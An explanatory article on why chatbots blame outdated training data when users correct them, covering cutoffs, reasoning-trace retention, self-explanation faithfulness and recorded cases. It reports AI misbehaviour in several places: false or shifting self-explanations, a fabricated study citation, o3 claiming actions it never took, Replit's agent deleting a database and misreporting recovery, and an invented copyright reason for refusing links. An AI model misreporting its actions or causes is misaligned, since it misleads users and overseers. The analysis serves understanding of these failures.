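# Why chatbots blame outdated data when told they are wrong

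## What happens in the exchange, and how a chatbot writes its reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot sometimes apologizes, says that its training data may be old or incomplete, and offers to work the answer out again. The remark about the data is an *outdated-data explanation*, a claim about why the first answer was wrong. The claim is sensible for some questions, because a model that learned from text up to a certain month has learned little or nothing about what came later, but for other questions it cannot be true.

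This example is invented, but recorded conversations contain similar replies. A user asks a chatbot how many days it is from 3 March to 17 May, counting 3 March to 4 March as one day, and the chatbot answers 74. The correct answer is 75, because there are 28 days from 3 March to 31 March, 30 in April and 17 in May. The user says that 74 is wrong. The chatbot apologises, writes that its data may be outdated, recalculates and gives 75.

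The number of days between the two dates cannot become outdated. It is the same every year, because March and April always have 31 and 30 days and the leap day falls before 3 March. The model also had the same training data when it answered 75 as when it answered 74, which counts against old data as the explanation. More likely, the model made a mistake in the addition or left out both end dates, which gives 74.

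A *challenge* is any user turn that questions or denies the previous answer, with or without evidence. The wording matters. If the user had only asked "Are you sure?", the question would give almost no evidence about whether 74 is correct, because people ask it after right answers as well as wrong ones. A chatbot that abandons 74 in response happens to be right, but the same habit would make it abandon a correct 75. If the user had instead written that the answer is 76, which comes from counting both end dates, the correction would also be wrong, and the chatbot could make a new error by agreeing.

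In two or three sentences, the chatbot admits the error, apologises, names a cause and gives a new answer. Each of these can be right or wrong independently of the others. In the original version, the chatbot is right to admit an error and apologise, and its new answer is correct, but the cause it names is false. If it adopts the user's 76 instead, it is still right to admit an error, but its new answer is wrong. If it had started with the correct answer, 75, and abandoned it when asked whether it was sure, it would have had nothing to admit or apologise for, and it would be using outdated data to explain an error that never happened. It could also correctly identify the slip, a day lost in adding up March, but then make a new one and answer 77.

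With a calendar, the user can check the chatbot's admission that it was wrong and its new answer in a minute, but can't directly check its explanation for the error. Because 75 is correct, the explanation before it seems more credible than is justified.

### How the model produces the reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

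The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer feeds the model existing text and adjusts its internal numbers to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a value of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes the model at this stage as a passive observer, since its own output never affects what it sees next. The next phase, post-training, typically adjusts only the text that the model writes in the assistant's role, and it can select for things other than likelihood, such as success at a task or human approval.

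The model keeps no running memory of the exchange. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide to conversation state, and a conversation continues because the application, or a storage service behind it, supplies the earlier messages again. When the user objects, the model receives the question, the chatbot's answer of 74 and the objection, and it continues that text. An apology is a very likely next line, whether or not the number was wrong.

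It is harder to explain why a chatbot blames old data when an arithmetic slip would serve as well. Knowing how chatbots predict text does not settle this. People have written a great deal about chatbots' old training data, which may make that explanation likely in a chatbot's apology, but this is a guess until someone changes the training and checks the effect.

In the example, the chatbot blames outdated data before it recalculates. Unless it had already redone the sum in hidden working, it gave a cause for the error before it had the right answer, let alone found where the first attempt went wrong. It may then have recalculated by running code or writing out the months one by one, or it may simply have produced another number.

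### What the model has to work with, and what it lacks

A model's context is the text it can draw on while writing. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), every message so far, tool results, attached documents and the reply in progress. Anthropic calls this a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the data the model was trained on. When a model blames outdated data for an error, it cannot open its training data to check the dates on the documents. Anything it writes about the data's age comes from what it learned in training or from a line in the system prompt.

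Much of what would help to explain the 74 may be missing. Many current models write out their working before the visible answer, in a *reasoning trace* that the user often cannot read. If the chatbot lost a day somewhere in its trace, the trace is the best evidence of the cause, and whether the model still has it at the next turn depends on the product:

- OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the visible messages carry over from turn to turn and the reasoning does not.
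- For its openly downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the reasoning once the final answer is out, though calls to outside functions can stay.
- Newer OpenAI models can keep it. The conversation-state guide offers a setting that puts the available reasoning from all earlier turns back into the context, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists persisted reasoning among that model's features.
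- Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On older Opus and Sonnet models and on every Haiku model its service strips the reasoning out.

A few years ago, it was fair to say that chatbots forget their reasoning immediately, but that is now true of only some products.

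The model that explains the 74 may not be the one that wrote it. Services route conversations between models, or switch to another when the first is unavailable. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns developers that when a conversation moves to a model that cannot read the earlier model's reasoning, the service drops that reasoning. The visible 74 stays in the transcript as the assistant's words, normally with no label showing which model wrote them, and the new model apologises for it in the first person.

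Web search leaves a similar gap. If the chatbot searched, the query and results usually stay in the context, unless the application has cleared them to save space. But there is typically no record of why it did not search, which a user who gets a stale answer about last week's election would want to know.

Only the visible text is certain to remain, but a model can infer a good deal from it. A model that works out 75 and compares it with 74 can infer that it left out a day. Any reader of the transcript could infer the same, so a sensible diagnosis alone does not show that the model had access to anything more than the text.

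### Whether the actual cause is within reach

Some writers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the stateless design. The essay *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that because only the text carries over from one turn to the next, a chatbot's explanation can match its earlier reasoning only by coincidence. In *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, a newsletter post from the early months of ChatGPT, the management professor Ethan Mollick wrote that the system has "no way of explaining its decisions".

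The premise is broadly right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. To predict a token, the model computes a stack of internal states for every position in the context. These states are lists of numbers, and each layer of the network computes its own from those of the layer below. Through a mechanism called attention, each position can draw on the states at earlier ones. So when the model replies to the objection, it can draw on its internal states over the question and its own earlier words, as well as the characters "74". Those states may carry information about how it arrived at 74. In the usual design, attention only runs backwards, so an objection added at the end does not change the earlier states. The same model, given the same text, computes the same states again, apart from small rounding differences.

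Products often break those conditions. If a service has removed the reasoning trace, the model computes its states over the answer without the reasoning that preceded it. If a different model has taken over, it computes its own states, which may not resemble those behind the original answer.

Commenters on the LessWrong essay suggested that the model might rebuild its first computation in this way, and the essay's writer granted that this was a weak point in the argument. Another commenter doubted that the model could replay all of it. Some of those doubts do not fit the usual design, in which earlier words keep their positions and later words do not alter them. One is a good objection, because the top layer determines the token and the model would have to rebuild that layer's results in a lower layer, with fewer layers left in which to use them. The discussion also included the question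 of why a model would explain itself accurately, since training has no way to reward an accurate explanation over one that merely resembles what a human would write.

A model may therefore have a route to the actual cause of its answer, but whether it uses that route has to be tested. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes the explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. That computation may reuse what drove the answer or build a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading transcripts cannot show which happened, because a model might draw on a cause without naming it. G. and Lindsey found that editing a model's internal states can change what it later reports about its own answer, though Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls such abilities highly unreliable.

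### The terms for judging an explanation

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's model page for GPT-6 Astra gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search among the tools the model can use. Outdated data is most believable as an explanation when the question concerns something that changed after the cutoff and the chatbot did not search. The number of days between March and May does not change, so outdated data is not a believable explanation for getting it wrong.

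*Preference training* is the part of post-training that rewards the replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. It can improve answers, because a rater can check whether 75 is correct. The rater has no comparable way to check the chatbot's explanation of why it first wrote 74, so can reward the explanation only for sounding plausible or polite. Mollick made a rougher version of this point when he wrote that pleasing the user often takes priority over accuracy.

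*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a view because the user holds it, when the evidence does not support it. A chatbot is sycophantic if it accepts 76 because the user wrote 76, but not if it gives up 74 after redoing the sum, even though the user had asked for the change.

A chatbot's account of why it gave an answer is a *self-explanation*. The reason it gives is the *stated cause*, and whatever produced the answer is the *actual cause*. The self-explanation is *faithful* when the stated cause is the actual cause. The usual way to find the actual cause is a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one thing in the input, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model explains a small program that multiplies a random number by *max*, rounds down and adds *min*. The model traces each step correctly, but about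 87% of the time it then gives the range of results as *min* to *max*, when its own steps lead to *min* to *max* + *min*. Missing information is unlikely to be the cause, since the correct derivation appears just above the wrong summary. The researchers edit the input, measure how the error rate changes, and report which suspected causes made a difference and which did not.

An explanation can also be accurate without being based on the model's internal state. Lindsey distinguishes the accuracy of a self-report from its grounding, which requires that the report would change if the internal state it describes were different. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard network design, because training taught it to, without inspecting its own workings. Similarly, a chatbot that said "My data may be outdated" after every error would sometimes be right, even though its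 explanation didn't depend on what caused the error.

When the account is false, it is usually called *confabulation*, neuropsychologists' term for a fluent false account that someone gives without intending to deceive. A commenter on the LessWrong essay recalls the standard example. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain. The half that controls most speech saw a chicken claw, the other half saw a snowy field, and the patient's left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken coop. Applied to a chatbot, the word describes the text and leaves open whether the chatbot has anything like the patient's sincerity.

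Chatbots can also give doubtful explanations of their own answers without blaming something external, and in some settings such blame is rare. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three exam answers to the ages of their writers, then revealed the correct matches and asked what had led to each choice. A keyword search for replies that blamed the text or stood by the original reasoning flagged 4 of 603 sessions, some of which had no error to explain. DeepSeek V4 instead cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. When shown the answers without any context, it had matched 23% of them correctly, below the one in three expected from guessing, with an average stated confidence of 88%.

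## Recorded conversations in which chatbots explain their errors

*Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023) presents a short conversation that ends with ChatGPT blaming outdated data. Davis, a publishing consultant, has studied the link between media and citations since graduate school, so he was likely to notice a false claim about it. He first asked whether childhood vaccination causes autism, and ChatGPT correctly answered that there is no evidence that it does. He then asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT said they can and cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes the journal *Science*. The study had supposedly found that articles mentioned in tweets received 9% more citations on average than other articles.

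He had never heard of the study. He searched the literature and press releases from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) for about 20 minutes, then contacted an editor at *Science* who covers science communication, but found nothing. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it apologised and wrote that it had made a mistake and could not find any such study from the AAAS. It added that there were several studies of social media and scientific articles, but none from that organisation.

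Davis then asked ChatGPT how it had made the mistake. It replied that it can give incorrect information when its training data are incomplete or outdated, and that it had been wrong about the source because it lacked the most recent information about tweets and citations. It added, "My knowledge was cut off in 2021," and apologised again. Davis objected that this avoided his question, since being out of date does not explain how ChatGPT came up with a study that nobody could find.

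### Why the 2021 cutoff cannot be the cause

He was right, regardless of whether or when the AAAS published the study. If it published the study before the cutoff, ChatGPT's first answer was correct and there is no error to explain. If it published the study later, outdated training data would have prevented ChatGPT from citing it. If the study never existed, which is by far the most likely case, newer data would not have contained it either.

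Old data can make a chatbot overlook a recent study or repeat a figure that researchers have since corrected, but it cannot make the chatbot produce the name of an organisation and a figure of 9%. ChatGPT also had no web search at the time, so it had not searched for anything when it wrote "I cannot find".

The other half of the explanation, that the data were incomplete, is harder to dismiss, because a model may be more likely to invent a reference when it has learned little about the subject. But ChatGPT had just written that several studies of the subject existed, not that it had none to cite. Incomplete data could explain why it had no AAAS study to offer, but not why it offered one anyway.

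Readers of the post suggested possible causes of the false citation. One thought that ChatGPT had picked it up from a text that mentioned an AAAS study. Another thought that ChatGPT had learned that passages of this type often refer to the AAAS, and had written such a reference itself. The conversation is consistent with both. To choose between them, someone would need to search the training data for the false citation, or change the question and see when the AAAS study appears. Ruling out the training cutoff doesn't require knowing the actual cause.

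Two more readers described similar inventions by ChatGPT but got different replies when they questioned it. One reader's husband asked for the page number of a quotation that he could not find in the book, and ChatGPT admitted that it had made up the quotations and had no access to the books. Another reader asked whether it had invented several scientific papers, and it answered that it only cites papers that exist. Neither reader posted a transcript. If they remembered correctly, ChatGPT responded to much the same error by blaming its cutoff in one conversation, admitting the invention in another and denying it in a third, all within two months of its release.

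### Other causes that chatbots have named

Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), contains further examples from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats between volunteers and OpenAI's models. In one, a user asks GPT-4 about the asteroid Perdix, and the chatbot gives its catalogue number as 11195. The user asks whether it isn't 8758, and the chatbot agrees and apologises. The user then asks why it wrote 11195, and whether it hallucinated.

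The explanation changes as the user keeps asking. The chatbot first blames "an error in the information provided", which mostly restates the mistake. It then blames an error in processing the information and says it cannot hallucinate because it has no sensations. When the user points out that hallucination is a well-known problem in AI, the chatbot correctly defines the term as producing incorrect or nonsensical output, but still says its own incorrect output was something else. Finally, when the user asks where the wrong number came from, it mentions its training data, which has a 2021 cutoff, and says it may have mixed up two pieces of information.

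A mix-up is a sensible guess, since there are so many numbered asteroids. The cutoff is irrelevant, because an asteroid keeps its number. But both explanations appear in the same reply, and a user who doesn't know that the numbers are permanent could easily think 11195 used to be right.

In another conversation from Erdal's thesis, a user asks for the driver page for an Acer laptop and gets one wrong link after another. The chatbot eventually writes that the link may have changed "since I last checked", but it had never checked the link. It had written an address that looked right. Its explanation resembles the outdated-data one, and is more believable than the one ChatGPT gave about the AAAS study, because companies do move their web pages.

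Chatbots also change their explanations when users find them unconvincing. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports a conversation with one of Meta's Llama models on the search engine DuckDuckGo. When the user asked for links to its sources, the chatbot replied that it could not give any because links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement. After the user said this made no sense, the chatbot wrote that its training data did not include web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. It added that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy and should not have made the claim about copyright.

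The last of these replies is the most candid, and part of it may be true. DuckDuckGo could well have put such an instruction in the system prompt, which the model could read but the user could not. But the user had no way to check, and the chatbot had already abandoned one explanation as soon as it was questioned. A reader of the exchange cannot tell whether the model finally gave the true cause or only stopped changing its explanation because the user stopped asking.

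In another of their examples, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a male surgeon. When the user asked why it had assumed that the surgeon was a man, it gave a different kind of cause, a "subconscious bias" that reflected historical stereotypes. The word "subconscious" describes people, and nobody knows whether it applies to Gemini. The rest of the explanation could be tested by asking for a hundred stories about surgeons and counting the men, then doing the same for another profession.

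In three incidents from 2025, chatbots gave false or conflicting accounts of what they had done or what had happened to them. The research group Transluce reported in April that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as running code on its own laptop, and defended these claims when confronted. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database and wrongly told him that he could not restore it. In August, xAI's chatbot Grok gave conflicting reasons for the suspension of its account on X. The Replit user could check the agent's claim by trying to restore the data, but Grok's users had no similar test because the reason for the suspension lay with X.

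### A chatbot that would not admit its error

A chatbot can also fail by refusing to accept a correction. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from 13 September 2026 in which the content creator Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter *e* appears in "seventeen". The correct answer is four, but ChatGPT answers three. It spells the word correctly, letter by letter, and still concludes that there are three. Husk tells it repeatedly that it has just spelled out four, until it says "Alright" and falls silent. He asks whether it now agrees, and it says the answer is still three.

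Husk had gotten a wrong answer from the voice mode with the same word before. In July, the day after OpenAI released a new voice model called GPT-Live-1, the technology site Gizmodo reported that the model had answered "two".

In the September video, ChatGPT did not apologise or blame its data. It had all the information it needed to correct itself in the letters it had just spoken. Seen alone, this conversation might suggest that chatbots are too reluctant to abandon their claims, whereas the one about tweets might suggest that they abandon them too easily. The difference is not evidence of a trend, because a text chatbot discussing citations in 2023 and a voice model counting letters in 2026 are different products doing different tasks.

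ChatGPT also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that the voice mode was still using GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so here. Husk asked why it does not do that when a user pushes back, and the employee called this a good point. Viewers learned that ChatGPT had misidentified its model only because the employee corrected it. A user trying to find out why it had miscounted would have started by blaming GPT-6.

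### Lie, bullshit or confabulation

Davis called ChatGPT's conduct a lie, which he defined as an intentionally false statement made to deceive. He contrasted this with bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech made without concern for whether it is true. Davis argued that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit because it puts together words that are statistically likely to follow one another. In his view, ChatGPT's admission turned this instance into a lie. A person who cited a study, gave its main result and then called it a mistake when asked for the reference would seem to have known all along that the claim was false.

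The argument depends on treating the later admission as evidence of what ChatGPT knew earlier, but chatbots make such admissions too freely for that. Erdal reproduces an exchange that two other researchers, Pütz and Esposito, staged to show this. They ask a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number, and it wrongly says no. When they ask whether it is sure, it apologises, writes that it misspoke and says that 9791 is prime. When they ask whether it is sure now, it apologises again and returns to its original answer. The chatbot apologised for a correct answer as well as a wrong one, so its apology is not evidence that it knew it was wrong.

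Davis seems to have moved towards this view. In the comments below his post, a reader argued that ChatGPT has no notion of truth and so cannot lie. In the discussion that followed, Davis thanked a commenter and wrote that ChatGPT was not really making mistakes and should not apologise for making up bullshit. The model may still have had some internal sign that the study was invented, but a transcript cannot show whether it did.

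The case for "bullshit" is stronger. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) describes the version that Hicks and colleagues proposed earlier that year. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because even if it has no intentions, its sentences look like attempts to state the truth.

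This describes ChatGPT's remark about its cutoff rather well. The remark would have sounded respectable after almost any error, and it had no visible connection to this one. But by the same reasoning, ChatGPT's correct answer about vaccines was also bullshit. The word is a judgement on how the system produces text in general, so it cannot help a user decide which of two replies to believe. If, as Davis puts it, a bullshitter cares only about persuading or flattering his listener, the word also does not fit the "seventeen" video very well, because ChatGPT neither persuaded nor flattered Husk.

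Magnus and colleagues apply the word to chatbots' apologies. A serious apology accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to doing better. They argue that a chatbot can do neither, because it lacks the necessary beliefs about itself and is not a moral agent. They accept, for the sake of argument, that treating a chatbot's factual statements as if they were assertions can be useful, because those statements direct the user to things in the world. An apology directs the user only back to the chatbot.

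An outdated-data explanation falls somewhere between the two. It is about the chatbot and usually comes with an apology, but it is also a factual claim. Because it can be true or false, it can inform or mislead the user more than the apology can. Magnus and colleagues also write that apologies would be informative if a chatbot apologised more for more serious mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had made none. Likewise, "My data may be outdated" would be informative if the chatbot wrote it about last year's prices but not about an asteroid's number.

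Some writers prefer the term "confabulation". Pantsar and Fabry quote the journalist Benj Edwards, who argued in 2023 that the word suits chatbots because they do something like what the brain does when it convincingly fills a gap in a person's memory. The AAAS study seems to fit this description, as does the laptop conversation, in which the chatbot refers to a check that never happened. The "seventeen" example does not, because ChatGPT had the letters and miscounted them rather than filling a gap.

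The comparison with human confabulation also fits the AAAS study less well than it seems to. Pantsar and Fabry cite the philosophers Bortolotti and Cox, who describe a person who believes the confabulated story and may hold on to it against counterarguments. ChatGPT gave up the AAAS study as soon as Davis asked for the source. The voice mode did hold on to its story, but in that case nothing was missing.

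Pantsar and Fabry reject all these terms, along with "hallucination". They draw on Lakoff and Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps us understand one thing by mapping onto it what we know about another. They say a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because there is no workable way to map one onto the other, or because the thing we are borrowing from is itself unclear. In their view, "hallucination" fails in all three ways, because researchers disagree about what the term covers, hallucinating requires conscious experience, and it is a fault of perception, whereas a chatbot's errors occur in producing language.

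They make two main complaints about the word "confabulation". The first is that psychologists and philosophers use it for so many different things, from symptoms of dementia to the behaviour of healthy people in decision-making experiments, that its meaning is unclear. The second is that a clearer, narrower meaning, false memory, does not fit chatbots. A person who confabulates in this sense seems to remember an event from his own past, and there is no evidence that a chatbot remembers its past in this way. They add that human confabulation helps people make sense of their own lives, and they see no evidence of that in chatbots either.

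The complaint about memory is a strong one in the laptop conversation. "Since I last checked" sounds like a memory, and calling it a confabulation could lead readers to assume wrongly that it comes from something like a faulty record of an earlier visit to the page. But Pantsar and Fabry are writing about factual errors in general, and their objections matter less when "confabulation" only describes the text of a false self-explanation, not how the chatbot produced it.

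They end by asking what we would lose if we stopped using mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. For the conversation about tweets, we would lose little, because none of the three words helps someone who has read it find the actual cause.

### How often chatbots blame old data

Conversations like these show that chatbots blame outdated data and that at least some of those explanations cannot be true. They can't be used to estimate how common such explanations are, because people publish the conversations that surprise or amuse them. A user who received a correct explanation for an ordinary mistake would have little reason to post it. Davis chose topics that ChatGPT might get wrong, and Husk is known for making the voice mode look foolish.

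Large collections of conversations are a better place to look, though Erdal's numbers show how far a search can be from a count. He started with 990,372 conversations. He kept those in English with at least six turns, counting the user's and the chatbot's turns separately, and removed any with blocks of computer code or with more than a fifth of their turns flagged as toxic. That left 97,729. He then searched them in two ways:

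- In the users' turns, he looked for openings such as "no" and "actually" and for words such as "wrong" and "incorrect". This led him to four relevant conversations, and he came across a fifth by browsing.
- In the chatbot's turns, he looked for two replies in a row with "apolog" among the first 50 words. He inspected 161 such sequences and found another 19 relevant conversations.

Erdal wanted examples of users who kept pursuing an error over several turns, and his filters excluded anyone who gave up after one objection. His total of 24 is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots make errors, apologise or explain themselves. He also grouped the examples by what users did, such as correcting the chatbot or complaining to it, rather than by the causes the chatbot gave, so his thesis does not give a rate for the outdated-data explanation.

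Counting apologies would not show how often chatbots blame outdated data. In one recorded conversation, a user asks GPT-3.5 about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case about a woman who asked doctors to disconnect her respirator. The chatbot describes a 17-year-old whose parents refused her blood transfusions. When the user corrects it, it apologises and describes a woman in a persistent vegetative state. The user explains that the woman made the decision herself, and the chatbot apologises again, tells the user "You are correct", and says she was in a coma. It gets the facts right only after the user pastes in a long passage about the case. The chatbot apologises three times in this exchange and never blames anything more specific than "confusion".

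Researchers could still use WildChat for a proper count by taking every turn in which a user objects to an answer and recording how often the next reply mentions a cutoff or old data. The result would apply mainly to older models, because the conversations Erdal started from date from April 2023 to April 2024, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of them and GPT-4 in the rest. A larger release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, includes somewhat newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. Researchers would also have to check which of the disputed facts had changed since the model's cutoff, because in those cases the chatbot's explanation may have been correct.

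## When outdated data is the real cause, and how to test it

Sometimes a chatbot that blames old data is probably right. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes asking Meta's Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed medical attention. The model answered from older, looser American limits and did not mention that the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. Meta gives the model's cutoff as December 2023, so if a user had objected, "My data may be outdated" would have been a reasonable explanation.

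### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model usually knows less about the last year or two before its cutoff than about earlier years. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. Training data that end in December may contain four years of writing about one election and only a few weeks of writing about the next. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall world events, found fairly steady accuracy for events from 2015 to 2022 and a clear drop for 2023 to 2025. The tested models' cutoffs fall within that last period, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop involves events from before the cutoffs.

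To locate the drop more precisely, Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, had another model score each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score changed abruptly. xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic gives January 2025 as that model's cutoff, so its scores were already lower for events in the nearly two years before the cutoff. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may first have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text.

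The earlier drop may have another explanation. Twelve of the 35 models tested, from nine companies, show their first drop in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may have used the same collection of web pages. The final drops are easier to trust because they come at different dates for different models.

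A model can also learn the new version of a page and still favour the old one. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date of the source version that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next, so the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

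For RedPajama, an openly available model, the lowest perplexity came in mid-2019, even though its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. When Cheng and colleagues searched those data, they found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. There were two reasons:

- Many developers take web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Its 2023 collections still contain copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016.
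- Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies with small differences, such as extra spaces. The model then trains on the same old text several times.

The number of copies also mattered for Pythia, another set of models. Its training data contained three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and perplexity fell sharply at that month. In a version trained without the extra copies, the dip disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. So a chatbot can give an outdated answer even when the newer fact was in its training data.

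The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, including inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model's last drop came in September 2023. Its effective cutoff could therefore be about two years earlier for share prices than for news. But exact prices are harder to remember than major events, so the age of the data may not be the only reason for the difference.

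### Where a model gets its own cutoff date

Because a model can't check its training data, the cutoff it gives may come from post-training, the system prompt or a guess based on the dates it saw in training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines a closely related question using OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. Before post-training, the model's answers to prompts about the current year averaged between 2011 and 2016, although its data ran to 2023. After training on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers instead trained it on the same examples with 200 added to every year, it answered 2223.

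They also measured the year implied by the model's grammar. A model will normally continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and a similar phrase about a year far in the future with "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. Across 13 models without post-training, this was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method missed by an average of 2.71 years, but it was designed to find the best-learned version of a source, which can be much older than the newest one.

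Using a system prompt, van Adrichem and colleagues got a version of OLMo 2 trained to use such prompts to state the requested year in 94.6% of 351 attempts, but the model's grammar implied that year in only 1.7%. The age of the data leaves a trace in the model, but the model doesn't seem to use it when asked for the year.

This may explain why models often give the wrong cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues compared three dates for each model:

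| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Last drop on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

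The answer from gpt-oss-120b is almost three years too early. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so the newer model may have learned the date from text by or about the older one, though this is a guess.

Models are also unreliable at reporting which facts they have learned. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions and, in a separate test, asked it to label each answer as known or guessed. It answered 76% of the harder questions correctly but labeled only 38% of the facts as known. It still chose correctly for 75% of the facts from before its measured cutoff that it labeled as guesses, compared with 33% of facts from after the cutoff. When the researchers told it to answer as if on an earlier date, the share of outcomes it labeled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. A model may do worse without options to choose from,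 but "I don't have that data" is weak evidence that the data is missing.

The system prompt can have a similar effect in an ordinary conversation. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when President Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2023. Its first answer identified no meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, one month later than the official date, it correctly answered 15 November. They caution that this may have been a guess, because by October the press was already discussing a visit.

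### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired asked several chatbots why a little before 9 am Eastern time, using the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it also suggested "sensational headlines" and misinformation could cause such confusion. The AI search service Perplexity also got it wrong, but Claude and Gemini did not.

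Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the model behind ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT decides when to search. Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and takes time. Automated systems decide whether to search based on the question and its context, and companies do not disclose exactly how.

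The Tow Center's test is weaker than it looks because there was far more coverage to find by 5 January, and OpenAI could have adjusted the search system in the meantime. ChatGPT might also have searched on the first morning and found nothing useful, in which case the decision to search would have been fine. But the Associated Press had already reported the capture by 8:35 am that day, in *Trump captures Maduro after ‘large-scale strike’ on Venezuela* (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026).

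Wired's test gives better support for the Tow Center's conclusion. In *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Wired reports that Claude first said it had no information about the event as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly. Claude's training data were also too old, so old data alone do not lead to a wrong answer. However, the two products may use different search systems, and the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT tried to search.

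ChatGPT might have answered correctly with newer training data or a successful search. No company can retrain a model within hours of an event, so search is the more useful thing to fix. But neither old data nor a failed search fully explains the denial. Old data can explain why a model has no information about an event, but not why it insists that the event never happened.

Perplexity's mistake may have had another cause. A company spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. If so, the user could not have discovered the cause from the conversation.

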